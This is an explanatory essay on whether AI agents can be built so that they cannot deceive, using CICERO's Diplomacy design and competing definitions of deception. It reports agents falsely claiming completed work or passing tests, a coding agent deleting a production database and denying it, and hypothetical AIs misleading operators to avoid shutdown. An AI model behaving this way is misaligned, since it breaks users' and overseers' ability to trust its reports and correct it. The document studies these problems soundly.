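# Whether an AI agent can be built so that it cannot deceive

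## The claim that an agent cannot deceive, and the designs it is made for

An AI agent is a computer program that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses for itself what to do next. Agents write software, negotiate prices, manage files and play games, and most also send messages about what they have done or are about to do. People act on those messages, so it matters whether an agent might use them to deceive. Developers usually try to prevent this by rewarding honest answers in training and hoping the habit lasts. Some have instead tried connecting the agent's parts in a way that seems to make it unable to send a deceptive message. This is an architectural constraint, a limit on what an agent can do or say that comes from how its parts are connected rather than from its training.

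Makers and reporters have said that such agents do not deceive, or even that they cannot. The best documented case is CICERO, which Meta AI (2022) presented as the first program to play the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level. "Cicero does not lie", according to Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*. This is a strong claim, because people routinely lie in Diplomacy, and judging it requires some knowledge of how the parts of these agents work together.

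### The parts of an agent

The planner is the part of an agent that compares possible actions and picks one. It may be a search algorithm, a few hand-written rules, or a language model. In an example from *Do LLMs Dream of Discrete Algorithms?* (2025), a user tells an assistant program that he wants a Margherita pizza in twenty minutes. The planner has to decide what to do based on the time limit, the user's location, and the available ordering services.

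A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which words come next, so it can write fluent sentences. The agent also keeps a stored state, which is a record of its situation, past actions or plan, such as "order placed at 18:02, courier on the way". A message is any text that the agent sends out. The receiver is the person or program that forms beliefs from the agent's messages or actions. Actions count because a user who sees the courier set off learns something even without a message.

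### Two constraints

In a program that sells a used bicycle, a formula might calculate the next asking price from the offers so far and set it at 80 euros. A language model then puts that number into a sentence, perhaps "I could let it go for 80." A buyer who accepts the offer pays 80, however the model phrases it. The price is a planner-fixed action, meaning that the planner (here, the formula) alone chooses it and the language model cannot change it.

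*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against a negotiator built on this pattern. A program draws a private limit price, a degree of urgency and a stance that runs from conciliatory to aggressive. In each round it decides whether to offer, accept or reject, and at what price. It also generates cues for the tone of the message, which never change the decision. Zhang and colleagues trace this separation of strategy from wording to negotiating programs of 2018. The separation guarantees little about the words. In some of the negotiator's six variants, the tone does not reflect the program's true stance, so the buyer may get a wrong idea of whom he is dealing with even though the language model cannot change the price.

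The other constraint applies to the message. For example, a backup program copies files overnight and logs each one, then uses the log to fill in the blanks of a fixed sentence, "Copied __ of __ files". If the log shows that 412 of 415 files were copied, the message is "Copied 412 of 415 files". This is a state-derived message, one that the agent generates from a stored record of its situation or plan. The fixed sentence leaves the program no room to invent anything. If a language model writes the message from the record instead, the message can match the record more or less closely.

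The log is appealing because the usual alternative, in which a language model does the work and then describes it in its own words, can produce misleading reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with the logs of the same sessions. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had run no tests. Its log held twelve actions, all of them reading files or searching their text. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

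An agent's reports during a task are no more reliable. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had customer-service agents tag each reply with the stage the task had reached, and determined the correct tag from the state of the simulated environment. Two OpenAI models, gpt-4.1 and gpt-5.5, chose the correct tag more than 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but less than 12% of the time in the middle of the work. The newer gpt-6-astra made no mistakes mid-task once the scorers had removed a formatting wrapper, but it reported an unfinished stage about half the time when the task was complete. These errors need not be deceit, since a model can simply lose track. Where the surrounding software already holds the right answer, there is little reason to ask the model for it.

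*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) compared agents' reports with a direct check of the record on a live storage service that keeps data at several sites. Agents had to copy a file to a named site within 30 seconds and confirm that it had arrived. In 21 of 56 trials, the agent reported success although the file had not arrived in time. A check that ignored the agent and read the storage once, at the moment of the report, made that mistake in 1 of 56 trials. Of 16 deletions that had not gone through by the deadline, the agents reported 12 as complete, and the single reading passed 9. Changes in such a service take time to spread, and a single reading shows only one moment of that process, so a state-derived message can match its record and still be wrong about the world.

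### Agents that separate planning from wording

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) presents GRAIL, an agent that has both constraints and was built to play Avalon. In this party game, a hidden Evil minority tries to sabotage the group's missions. A probabilistic model stores GRAIL's estimate of how likely each player is to be Evil. Under a fixed rule, GRAIL proposes or approves a team only if these estimates make every member more likely Good than Evil. A language model writes GRAIL's side of the conversation from the same estimates. It never casts a vote, but it has some influence on the votes because it also reads the other players' chat and adjusts the estimates slightly up or down.

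GRAIL won 67% of its games in a controlled study with human players, so the design can compete. But the result is thin evidence about deception, because GRAIL plays only on the Good side, and Rahimirad and colleagues left out the game's special roles to study how deception is detected rather than how it is produced.

*BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) uses a separation similar to the one other developers rely on for honesty, but uses it to simulate a novice programming student for research on teaching. One component sets a goal, a frame of mind and a directive, and another writes the code and a running monologue from that directive. They are separated because language models tend to correct the beginner's errors they are supposed to imitate, while a component that only carries out a directive leaves the errors in. In a test with 71 people, participants could not reliably tell BEAGLE's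 work from that of real students.

### Why the constraints look sufficient

The case for them starts from motive. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, treats the pursuit of goals as a foundation for deception wherever honesty gets in a goal's way. It repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot sent for coffee, which might mislead its operators so that they do not switch it off before it has finished. If deception needs a goal, an agent whose talking part has none looks safe. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

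1. To deceive, an agent must pick a message for the sake of the false belief it will produce.
2. Picking a message for its effect takes both a goal and control over the wording.
3. The language model controls the wording but has no goal.
4. The planner has a goal but does not control the wording.
5. Therefore the agent does not deceive.

Some researchers would go further and remove the goals altogether. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces that a team led by Yoshua Bengio has made a safety case for a system that makes honest predictions and pursues no goals of its own.

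The argument does count against the crudest kind of deception, in which a single component works out that a lie would help and then writes it. Its weakness is the step from the parts to the whole agent. The premises allow for a planner that determines what goes into the record and so, indirectly, what the message is about. The argument also ignores actions, though receivers form beliefs from them too. A language model without a goal can still write falsehoods, because it can reproduce a lie as readily as any other pattern in its training text. CICERO's model learned from the messages of human players, and Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert who worked with Meta's team, told Vice that it had to overcome "the density of human lying in the training data". The opening premise is also disputable, since some definitions of deception require no intention.

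### Three claims

Someone who says that an agent cannot deceive may mean any of the following:

- The agent never states a falsehood.
- The agent never misleads, that is, never leaves a receiver with a false belief, by whatever means and with or without intention.
- The agent could not mislead, whatever it learned.

Deriving an agent's messages from its state does not guarantee that they are true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A truthful answer matches the facts, while an honest one matches the speaker's beliefs, which may be mistaken. If we treat an agent's record as its beliefs, an agent whose messages match its record has something like honesty. When the log lists a file as deleted but a copy survives at another site, the message "deleted" is honest in this sense but false.

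Requiring that an agent never mislead is different from requiring that it never say anything false, and neither requirement implies the other. If an agent reads nine of ten files and reports only on those nine, every sentence in the report may be true and the reader may still believe the review was complete. An agent can also say something false without misleading anyone, if nobody believes it. Similarly, Goff told Vice that in Diplomacy, you don't trust a player who is attacking you when he tells you his moves, whether or not he is telling the truth.

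The claim that an agent could not mislead, whatever it learned, is about what is possible, so no amount of good behaviour can establish it. A thousand honest games show how the agent behaved with the training it had and the opponents it met, but not what it would do after more training or with more to gain. Supporting the claim requires an argument from how the agent's parts are connected, and that argument has to hold for every planner and every language model that training might produce in those positions. A single counterexample with the same connections defeats the claim, even if no one has ever built that agent. Architectural constraints are of interest because of this claim, since nobody expects training to make it true.

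Published statements about CICERO differ on this point. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) reported that control through the planner made the agent "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", which describes how it behaved and allows for exceptions. Vice called it "totally honest" but reported in the same article that CICERO withholds information that would put it at a disadvantage. An agent can withhold information without ever stating a falsehood, but it is much less clear whether it can do so without ever misleading anyone.

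### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game, set in Europe from 1901, in which seven players each control one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player who gains 18 supply centres wins outright. Players command armies and fleets. On each movement turn, they order every unit to hold, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit; fleets can also carry armies across water. Support decides most fights. When two units with equal support try to enter the same region, usually neither gets in, so a player without allies makes little progress. Before giving orders, players negotiate privately in pairs about anything they like; in CICERO's games they had five minutes. They then submit their orders simultaneously. Promises are not binding. If Italy agrees to support an Austrian army into Bohemia, Austria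 can't tell whether Italy meant it until the orders become public, and by then Austria has already committed its army.

CICERO's makers say it played this game largely honestly, and an outside assessment, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), also judged it less deceptive and less persuasive in its dealings with human players. However, *We need to talk about Cicero* argues that the program got around a loosely written rule against backstabbing and remained free to turn on its partners.

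The first step in resolving a disagreement like this is to define deception, because the same message can be deceptive under one definition and not under another. The second is to trace which components produce CICERO's messages and actions. One can then look for ways to mislead that the constraints leave open: true messages that mislead by omission, actions fixed by the planner that themselves create false beliefs, plans that change after the message is sent, and reported plans that are not the ones driving the agent. The next steps are to consider designs that remove the reason to mislead as well as the means, and then to test running agents. All of this is needed before one can say how much anyone may claim for an agent built not to deceive.

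## Choosing a definition of deception

Philosophers distinguish lying from deceiving, and an agent can do either without the other. Most of their writing on this concerns people, who plainly have beliefs and intentions. Researchers who study AI systems have had to choose substitutes for those beliefs and intentions, and different researchers have chosen different ones.

### Intention to cause a false belief

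On the traditional definition, a person lies when she tells someone else something she believes is false, intending the other person to believe it is true. In his survey of rival definitions, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), James Edwin Mahon points out that the statement may be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks the man is with his cousins. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, but the prisoner has still lied, and he would have lied even if the guards had not believed him.

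Traditionally, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause him to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Deceiving, unlike lying, therefore has to succeed. It can be done without saying anything, as when a householder packs a bag to make a thief think he is going on holiday. It can also be done with a true statement. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with Valentino the night before. If John concludes that she hasn't seen him this week, Mary has deceived John.

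Philosophers disagree about whether deceiving must be intentional. Thomas Carson and many others hold that it must, and use "mislead" as the wider term that also covers unintentional cases. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan took the other side in their 1977 paper "The Intent to Deceive". On their definition, which does not mention intention, one person deceives another by causing or allowing him to acquire or keep a false belief, or to lose or go without a true one. Critics reply that someone who merely goes without a true belief, such as a person who does not know the capital of Estonia, is ignorant rather than mistaken.

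Chisholm and Feehan define lying more narrowly. The speaker must make a statement she does not believe, and she must think the hearer is justified in believing both that she believes it and that she means him to think so. A robbery victim who falsely says "I have no money" is therefore not lying, because he does not think the robber is justified in trusting him. Carson's definition similarly implies that two hardened negotiators are not lying when they misstate their limits, if each expects the other to do so. If no Diplomacy player were justified in believing any other, such definitions would make "Cicero does not lie" true. But players do trust each other, because they could not otherwise form the alliances they need, so fewer messages are exempt than it might seem.

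### Whether a system without intentions can lie

In *Would AI Lie to You?*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist James Hendler uses the traditional definition, under which lying means intentionally saying something untrue to make someone believe it. He argues that an AI system has no intentions, so "a GenAI system cannot tell a lie".

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it applies to every AI system. By the same argument, a chatbot that a criminal has trained to steal people's savings cannot lie, and neither could CICERO without its constraints. A maker who relies on this argument has therefore said nothing about how the agent works.

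The argument also leaves out harm to the receiver. Communications of the ACM reports that a coding agent made by Replit erased a production database and then denied it. The denial was not a lie by Hendler's definition, but anyone who believed it would have been wrong about the database and might have delayed restoring it.

Hendler thinks that any intentions in such a system come from people, so if a company has its model keep a secret, the company, not the model, is hiding the information. That is reasonable where somebody gave the instruction. But *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) is concerned with deception that no human intended. It cites a negotiating program that, by bargaining with itself, learned to deceive without being designed to. In a case like that, someone ends up with a false belief that no person meant to cause.

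The premise that AI systems have no intentions is also open to dispute. In their 2023 survey *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues appeal to functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. On one version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A planner that compares moves and takes the one with the highest expected score comes close to having desires in this sense. Hendler's premise is therefore more plausible for a language model that only puts a plan into words than for the whole agent that contains the model.

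### Benefit to the sender

Biologists have a similar problem with animals, and some have solved it by leaving intention out. William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, whose definition Kenton and colleagues adapt for AI, call a signal deceptive if:

1. a receiver registers something, Y, from the sender;
2. the receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if Y meant X; and
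3. X is not the case.

A hoverfly, for example, has no sting but has the yellow and black bands of a wasp. A bird sees the bands (Y) and keeps away, which benefits the fly. Keeping away would be sensible if the bands meant a wasp (X), but there is no wasp. All of this is true regardless of what the fly intends, if it intends anything.

Kenton and colleagues' only change is to let Y include withholding a signal. Searcy and Nowicki had left withholding out because animals fighting or choosing mates do not expect cooperation from each other. An AI system is supposed to cooperate with its users, so it can deceive them by staying silent.

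They drop intention from the definition because it is difficult to attribute intentions to existing AI systems, and may remain so. Benefit is easier to measure in a program than in an animal, because developers set the program's objective. A response benefits the system if it lowers the system's loss or raises its reward. Requiring a benefit also separates deception from error, since an untrue report that gains the system nothing is an error. Errors have too many causes for anyone to remove them all, but developers can do more about deception because they can change what the system gains from. Whether the response helps or harms the receiver is irrelevant, so a white lie is still deceptive.

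The 2025 survey *AI Deception* gives a similar definition in a more formal way. At time *t* a sender emits a signal *Y*, and the receiver forms a belief *X* and takes an action *A*. The signal is deceptive if:

1. *A* brings the sender an actual or potential gain;
2. *A* is a rational response to *X*, under some model of limited rationality; and
3. *X* does not match what the sender believes.

Searcy and Nowicki compare the receiver's belief with the facts, whereas the survey compares it with the sender's belief. The two definitions can classify the same report differently. Suppose a storage program's log wrongly lists a file as copied, and the program earns reward whenever a customer accepts its report. The customer's belief is false and the program gains from it, so the report is deceptive under Kenton and colleagues' conditions. It is not deceptive under the survey's conditions, because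 the customer's belief matches the program's log.

The third condition of the survey's definition requires the sender to have a belief, or at least something that can stand in for one, even though the survey presents the definition as independent of anything like mental states. If an agent has a stored state, that state is an obvious candidate for the belief or its stand-in, so the condition is easier to apply to such an agent than to a language model on its own.

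### Mistakes and camouflage

A definition of deception that doesn't require intention may be too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to the dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false". By that definition, a white object deceives us when it looks red in a certain light. A speaker who announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, also deceives a listener who thinks the talk is about C. S. Lewis.

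Heather Roff accepts part of this consequence. In a 2020 essay for IEEE Spectrum, also called *AI Deception*, she describes camouflage and mimicry as deceptive. She adds that if deception does not require intention, existing AI agents can deceive in many ways. One of her examples is a badly specified tax assistant that leaves income off a return to reduce the chance that its user owes money.

Requiring a benefit to the sender excludes the coloured light and the ambiguous announcement, but it still counts mistakes that happen to benefit the sender. If a shopping assistant makes up a product feature once, by chance, and the sale raises its reward, the false claim meets all of Kenton and colleagues' conditions.

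*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives a still broader definition. A sender has an incentive to deceive a receiver about a fact hidden from the receiver if the sender's best policy meets three conditions. The policy changes the receiver's decision while the fact is hidden, it could not change that decision if the receiver saw the fact, and it leads to a different decision from the one the receiver would make if it saw the fact.

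In an example from Ward and colleagues, an AI system is equally likely to share a human's aims or to oppose them. The system chooses whether to help, and the human then chooses whether to shut it down. Staying on matters ten times as much to the system as acting according to its type, so it always helps. The human learns nothing from the help and leaves the system running, whereas a human who could see its type would shut down the hostile one. The definition also covers a system that denies a human access to information the system does not have, which few people would call deception. Ward and colleagues defend this breadth by arguing that safety-critical uses call for a high standard of truthfulness.

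A definition can exclude lucky mistakes by requiring a pattern. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in order to achieve some outcome other than the truth, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating a text. They judge a system by whether we would call the same pattern of behaviour deceptive in a human, and they do not require the system to have goals in any literal sense.

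The 2025 survey *AI Deception* suggests three signs that a false output is a strategy rather than a fluke. The output becomes more likely as the system gains more from it, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. The shopping assistant's single invention fails this test, but an assistant that invents features mainly for customers who are about to leave would probably pass. The drawback is that nobody can judge a single message by itself, because finding a pattern takes many runs.

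None of this excludes camouflage, which is systematic. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the definition. Someone who wants to blame the sender needs to know what it intended, but someone deciding whether to rely on an agent wants to know about its camouflage whether or not it was intended.

### Intention without a mind: the war game

In later work Ward brought intention back, in a form that a program can have. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that he had developed with other co-authors. It applies to structural causal games, which are games drawn as diagrams of what causes what. A sender S deceives a receiver T about a proposition if:

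1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false; and
3. S does not believe the proposition.

Belief and intention are defined here in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition was false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, meaning that it would be content with the other policy if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

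Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game between S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T scores 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong S alone, and otherwise 0. S scores 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

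Suppose that T attacks only when S retreats. S then scores as follows:

| | S defends, T holds back | S retreats, T attacks |
|---|---|---|
| S is strong | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| S is weak | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

S does better by defending, whatever its type, so it always defends. T therefore learns nothing about S's type from the defence. Since S is strong nine times in ten, T expects a payoff of 0.9 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking, so it holds back. Neither player can gain by changing its policy alone, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

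Suppose S is weak. T holds back, as it would if it had observed that S was strong, and it would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak. So T believes that S is strong, which is false.

The test for whether S intends T to hold back compares S's policy with the honest one, which is to defend only when strong. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would rather retreat and score 3 than defend and score 2. Only the effect on T keeps S from the honest policy, so S intends T to hold back. S also does not believe that it is strong, because it would have defended whatever it had observed and so fails the second half of the test for belief. All three conditions hold, so S deceives T. On average, S scores 2.9 with this policy instead of 2.8 with the honest one, and T scores 0.9 instead of 1.

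S deceives in this game by defending, without sending any message. To have an intention, it only needs a policy that it would give up if the effect on T were guaranteed. A planner can therefore deceive in this sense even if the agent has no language model.

Because the definition refers only to behaviour, Sahbane and colleagues could write a program that checks every possible situation in a game for deception, and use it while training agents. This works in a game this small, but larger games soon have too many situations to check. Whether an agent counts as intending to deceive also depends on which alternative policy it is compared with, so an evaluator has to decide what the honest alternative would have been.

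### Honesty as a match between claim and judgement

Some researchers define honesty instead of deception. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers treat dishonest reports as software defects. They define an "honesty bug" as a case where a system that has to communicate faithfully makes an explicit claim that conflicts with its own judgement at the time.

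Let *F* be 1 if the task requires faithful communication and 0 if not. For a proposition *p*, let *j* be 1 if the system judges *p* true when it makes its final claim and 0 if it judges *p* false. Let *c* be 1 if it claims *p* and 0 if it denies *p*. The system has an honesty bug if *F* = 1 and *j* ≠ *c* for at least one proposition where both *j* and *c* are defined.

For example, suppose an agent runs a set of software tests, notes in its reasoning that one failed, and then reports that all of them passed. This is an honesty bug if the written reasoning reflects the model's actual judgement. If the log records the failure but nobody can see the reasoning, the report is wrong, but it is unclear whether this is an honesty bug. If the surrounding software loses the failed result before the model sees it, the model may be faithfully reporting a mistaken judgement, which is not an honesty bug.

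Xiao and colleagues deliberately use a narrow definition. It leaves out omissions, implied claims and differences in confidence, so it would not cover Mary's answer about Valentino. It also leaves out lies in games such as Werewolf, where the rules permit deception and *F* is 0. By the same reasoning, no message in an ordinary game of Diplomacy could be an honesty bug unless someone had required the player to be honest.

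The definition has a more serious gap for agents that separate planning from wording, because it uses the judgement of the language model responsible for the claim. Suppose that the planner expects to attack Austria but gives the language model a record that describes a peaceful move. The model believes the record, in so far as it believes anything, and repeats it. Austria gets a false message from an agent whose planner has the correct information, but the definition does not count this as an honesty bug.

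### Honesty as a reason for trust

Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, argue that honesty is more than saying what one believes. People are also dishonest when they break promises or cheat at cards, which they can do without asserting anything. These cases share a connection to trust. An act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in the purpose of their shared activity, and dishonest to the extent that it gives objective reasons for distrust. Objective reasons are those a fully informed and well-meaning bystander would take into account, so a successful confidence trick is not honest merely because the victim trusts the trickster.

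Cooperating in conversation mostly means following the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims: say what you believe and have evidence for, give as much information as the exchange needs, be relevant and be clear. Saint Athanasius was rowing on a river when his persecutors, who didn't recognize him, asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He answered "Not far away" and rowed past them. He said what he believed, but he told them less than they needed, so his answer was dishonest, though less so than an outright lie.

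Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add a maxim about what is at stake for the listener. A woman who has seen a dry forecast can tell a man that it won't rain if he is deciding whether to take an umbrella. But if he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in rain, she should mention that the forecast could be wrong. An agent would break this maxim if it reported from a log it had reason to think was out of date, even if every message matched the log.

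The same act can be honest in one respect and dishonest in another. A poker bluff is dishonest as an assertion but honest as a move in the game, because players trust each other to follow the rules, which allow bluffing. One could say the same of a broken alliance in Diplomacy, so when people disagree about whether CICERO was honest, some may be judging its messages as assertions and others as moves in the game.

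This account limits what makers can say about their systems. We rely on an alarm clock, but we do not trust it in a way that would let it betray us. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues conclude that honesty applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons. They use this to criticize the proposal by Bengio's team for a goal-free predictor. They argue that if the predictor's safety depends on it not being an agent, its safety cannot also depend on honesty, so the team should speak of reliability instead. Makers who defend an agent by saying that its language model is only a tool cannot call the agent honest either. They can still claim that its messages reliably match its records, which is easier to check than honesty.

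### Five cases

The definitions are easiest to compare on particular cases:

- **Faulty record:** A log lists a file as deleted although a copy survives, and the agent reports "deleted". It gains nothing by this.
- **Selected truth:** A buyer asks about the condition of a bicycle. The seller's agent mentions the new brakes and leaves out the cracked frame, so that the buyer will think the bicycle sound and pay more.
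- **Dropped promise:** A purchasing agent tells a supplier that it will order 200 chairs on Friday, and plans to do so. On Thursday it finds a better offer. It says nothing, so that the supplier will keep the chairs in reserve.
- **Feint:** In a strategy game, an agent sends troops north so that its opponent will defend the north, and then attacks in the south. Park and colleagues report that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, learned to do this.
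- **Wording error:** A log shows that 412 of 415 files were copied, and the language model writes "All 415 files copied". The agent gains nothing.

The table shows whether each case counts as deceptive or, under the two definitions of honesty, as dishonest. Here the agent's stored state counts as its beliefs, and its planner's goals count as its intentions. The results also depend on the assumptions that the agent's reports have to be faithful and, for the trust-based account, that it is appropriate to treat the agent as a person.

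| Definition | Faulty record | Selected truth | Dropped promise | Feint | Wording error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional: intentionally causing a false belief | No | Yes | Promise: no. Silence: yes, if prolonging a false belief counts | Yes | No |
| Kenton and colleagues: benefit, compared with the world | No, but yes if the agent gained | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but yes if the agent gained |
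| 2025 survey *AI Deception*: benefit, compared with the sender's belief | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but possibly if the agent gained |
| Park and colleagues: systematic false beliefs | No | Yes, if regular | Yes, if regular | Yes, if regular | No |
| Sahbane and colleagues: three conditions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xiao and colleagues: claim against judgement | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the model judged that files were missing |
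| Nejati-Mehr and colleagues: reasons for distrust | No, unless it had reason to doubt the log | Yes | Yes | No, if the game allows feints | No, unless negligent |

An agent that does any of these five things can mislead. An architectural constraint on messages, such as a fixed sentence filled in from a log, prevents the wording error, which hardly any of the definitions treat as deception. Most of them do count the selected truth, the dropped promise and the feint as deception, and the constraint prevents none of these. It is more useful against a false message that an agent knowingly sends for gain, a case that is not in the table. Nearly everyone would call that deception, and it is probably what most people have in mind when they hear that an agent cannot deceive.

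The three conditions that Sahbane and colleagues use are the most suitable for judging such a claim. They cover actions and silence as well as statements, do not require anyone to settle whether a program has a mind, and do not count an agent as deceptive for acting on a faulty record. Applying them requires knowing how the agent would behave if circumstances were different, which outsiders often cannot find out. When they can't, Kenton and colleagues' conditions are a workable substitute, although they will sometimes count a lucky mistake as deception. The honesty-bug definition is useful for checking reports but too narrow to support a claim about a whole agent, because an agent could pass every such check and still do everything in the three middle columns.

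## Tracing where messages and actions come from: the case of CICERO

Under the three conditions that Sahbane and colleagues use, an agent deceives someone only if its effect on that person is part of its reason for acting as it does. One can look for such a reason in a program by checking what each part that helps produce an output selects for. CICERO suits this because Bakhtin and colleagues released its code and a long technical supplement. The system dates from 2022 and its 2.7-billion-parameter language model is small by today's standards, but a developer could connect a much larger model in the same way.

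In an example from the paper, CICERO plays Austria and proposes an alliance to Italy, suggesting that both would grow quickly if Italy supported Austria's army into Bohemia. The language model wrote this message from an intent, a set of planned actions for CICERO and its partner. In this case, the intent is for Austria's army to move from Vienna to Bohemia with support from Italy's army in Tyrolia.

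### Choosing the orders

CICERO first predicts what every player will do, using a model trained on human games. The model uses the board and CICERO's conversations to estimate how likely each player is to give each set of orders. By itself, this model is easily misled by false messages. In one test position, it gave a probability of about 94% to England convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the model gave 85% to Belgium.

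A planning algorithm called piKL corrects for this. It shifts each player's predicted behaviour towards orders that would score well for that player, with a penalty for straying far from what humans do. Given the corrected predictions, the planner picks for CICERO the set of orders *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + *λ* log *τ*(*a*)

Here *u*(*a*) is CICERO's expected share of the final score, which averages one seventh, or about 0.143, across the seven players. *τ*(*a*) is the probability that a human in CICERO's position would choose *a* after the same conversations, and *λ* is 0.003.

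The second term ties CICERO's orders to what it has said, because people who have agreed to go to Bohemia usually go there. But the tie is so weak that, in effect, it decides only between orders of nearly equal value. Suppose the conversation makes the agreed orders ten times as likely as some alternative. Their advantage in the second term is 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007, so CICERO chooses the alternative if it adds more than 0.7 percentage points to CICERO's expected share of the score.

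Bakhtin and colleagues designed the planner to output a single set of orders for CICERO so that its messages and actions would be consistent. When the turn ends, the program submits the latest set, so the planner determines CICERO's actions. Conversations affect the orders only through the predictions the planner uses.

### The partner's orders and the later turns

The intent must also include orders for the partner. The planner lists Italian orders that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely ones, both in its own prediction and according to a model of what human players talk about. It then picks the orders on that list that are best for CICERO, even if Italy is more likely to give others. If Italy's most likely orders have a probability of 40% and the support into Bohemia has 8%, the support qualifies, and CICERO will propose it if nothing else on the list is better for CICERO.

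This half of the intent is therefore closer to a wish than to a belief. That is harmless in a proposal, which Italy can recognize as one. But it means a message can match its intent perfectly and still differ from what the agent expects to happen.

To save time, CICERO does not plan moves for later turns. The model of what human players talk about generates them by continuing from the current turn's orders, and they become part of the intent. That model learned from labels that describe what players' messages implied they would do, whether or not they did it. When CICERO offers to help Italy next year, it is making the offer a human in its place would typically make, and the planner has no plan for next year that could make the offer sincere or insincere. Only CICERO's own orders for the current turn come directly from the plan it will act on if nothing changes.

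### Putting the plan into words

The program writes the intent out as text and gives it to the language model, together with the board, recent orders and all of CICERO's conversations. The model learned from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games, and many of those messages were lies. For example, a player might write "I'll leave Belgium alone" and then take Belgium. If each message had been labeled with the orders that its sender went on to give, the model would have learned from such cases to write "I'll leave Belgium alone" whenever it planned to take Belgium.

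Bakhtin and colleagues addressed this by training a second model to infer a player's orders from his conversations. They first scored each turn for lying, using the probability that another player would open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They removed the highest-scoring 5% of turns and trained the second model on the rest. It then labelled every message with the orders the message implied, as if the conversation had ended there in agreement. The false promise about Belgium would ideally be labelled "leaves Belgium alone", so that the language model learns to write it only when that is the plan.

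Park and colleagues' survey *AI Deception* reports that Meta trained CICERO on a "truthful" subset of the data, but only the labelling model was trained on that subset. The language model was trained on all the data, including the lies, and learned to connect the lies with plans that would have made them true. On 194 messages that Meta had labelled by hand, the orders the labelling model inferred included the right ones 97% of the time, compared with 93% before the suspect turns were removed.

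The language model learned only by imitating people and was never rewarded for winning. This is evidence for CICERO's makers, because it rules out one familiar way for a model to learn to lie. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the people it imitates were trying to win. During play, the program also prompts the model to write for a player rated in roughly the top fifth, so it imitates people whose messages tended to work.

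CICERO's makers gave the language model the true plan for a practical reason. Noam Brown, one of them, said in a Stanford lecture that the best Diplomacy players lie only rarely, when the gain outweighs the loss of trust. The part of CICERO that estimates its score does not take the conversations as input, so it cannot weigh a lie's gain against the lost trust. Brown said that a version that included them was possible but would have needed far more data. A developer with that data could keep every connection described so far and let the planner pick a false intent whenever a lie would improve CICERO's expected score.

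### How often the words match the plan

Two Diplomacy experts judged unfiltered messages from three versions of the language model in 126 game positions. The table shows the share of messages consistent with the agent's plan.

| What the model could see | Consistent with the plan |
|---|---|
| Conversations only | 76.2% (96 of 126) |
| Conversations and board | 83.3% (105 of 126) |
| Conversations, board and intent (CICERO) | 92.9% (117 of 126) |

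The intent reduced contradictions from 21 to 9. The experts were members of Meta's team and had selected the positions for being interesting, but they did not know which version wrote each message.

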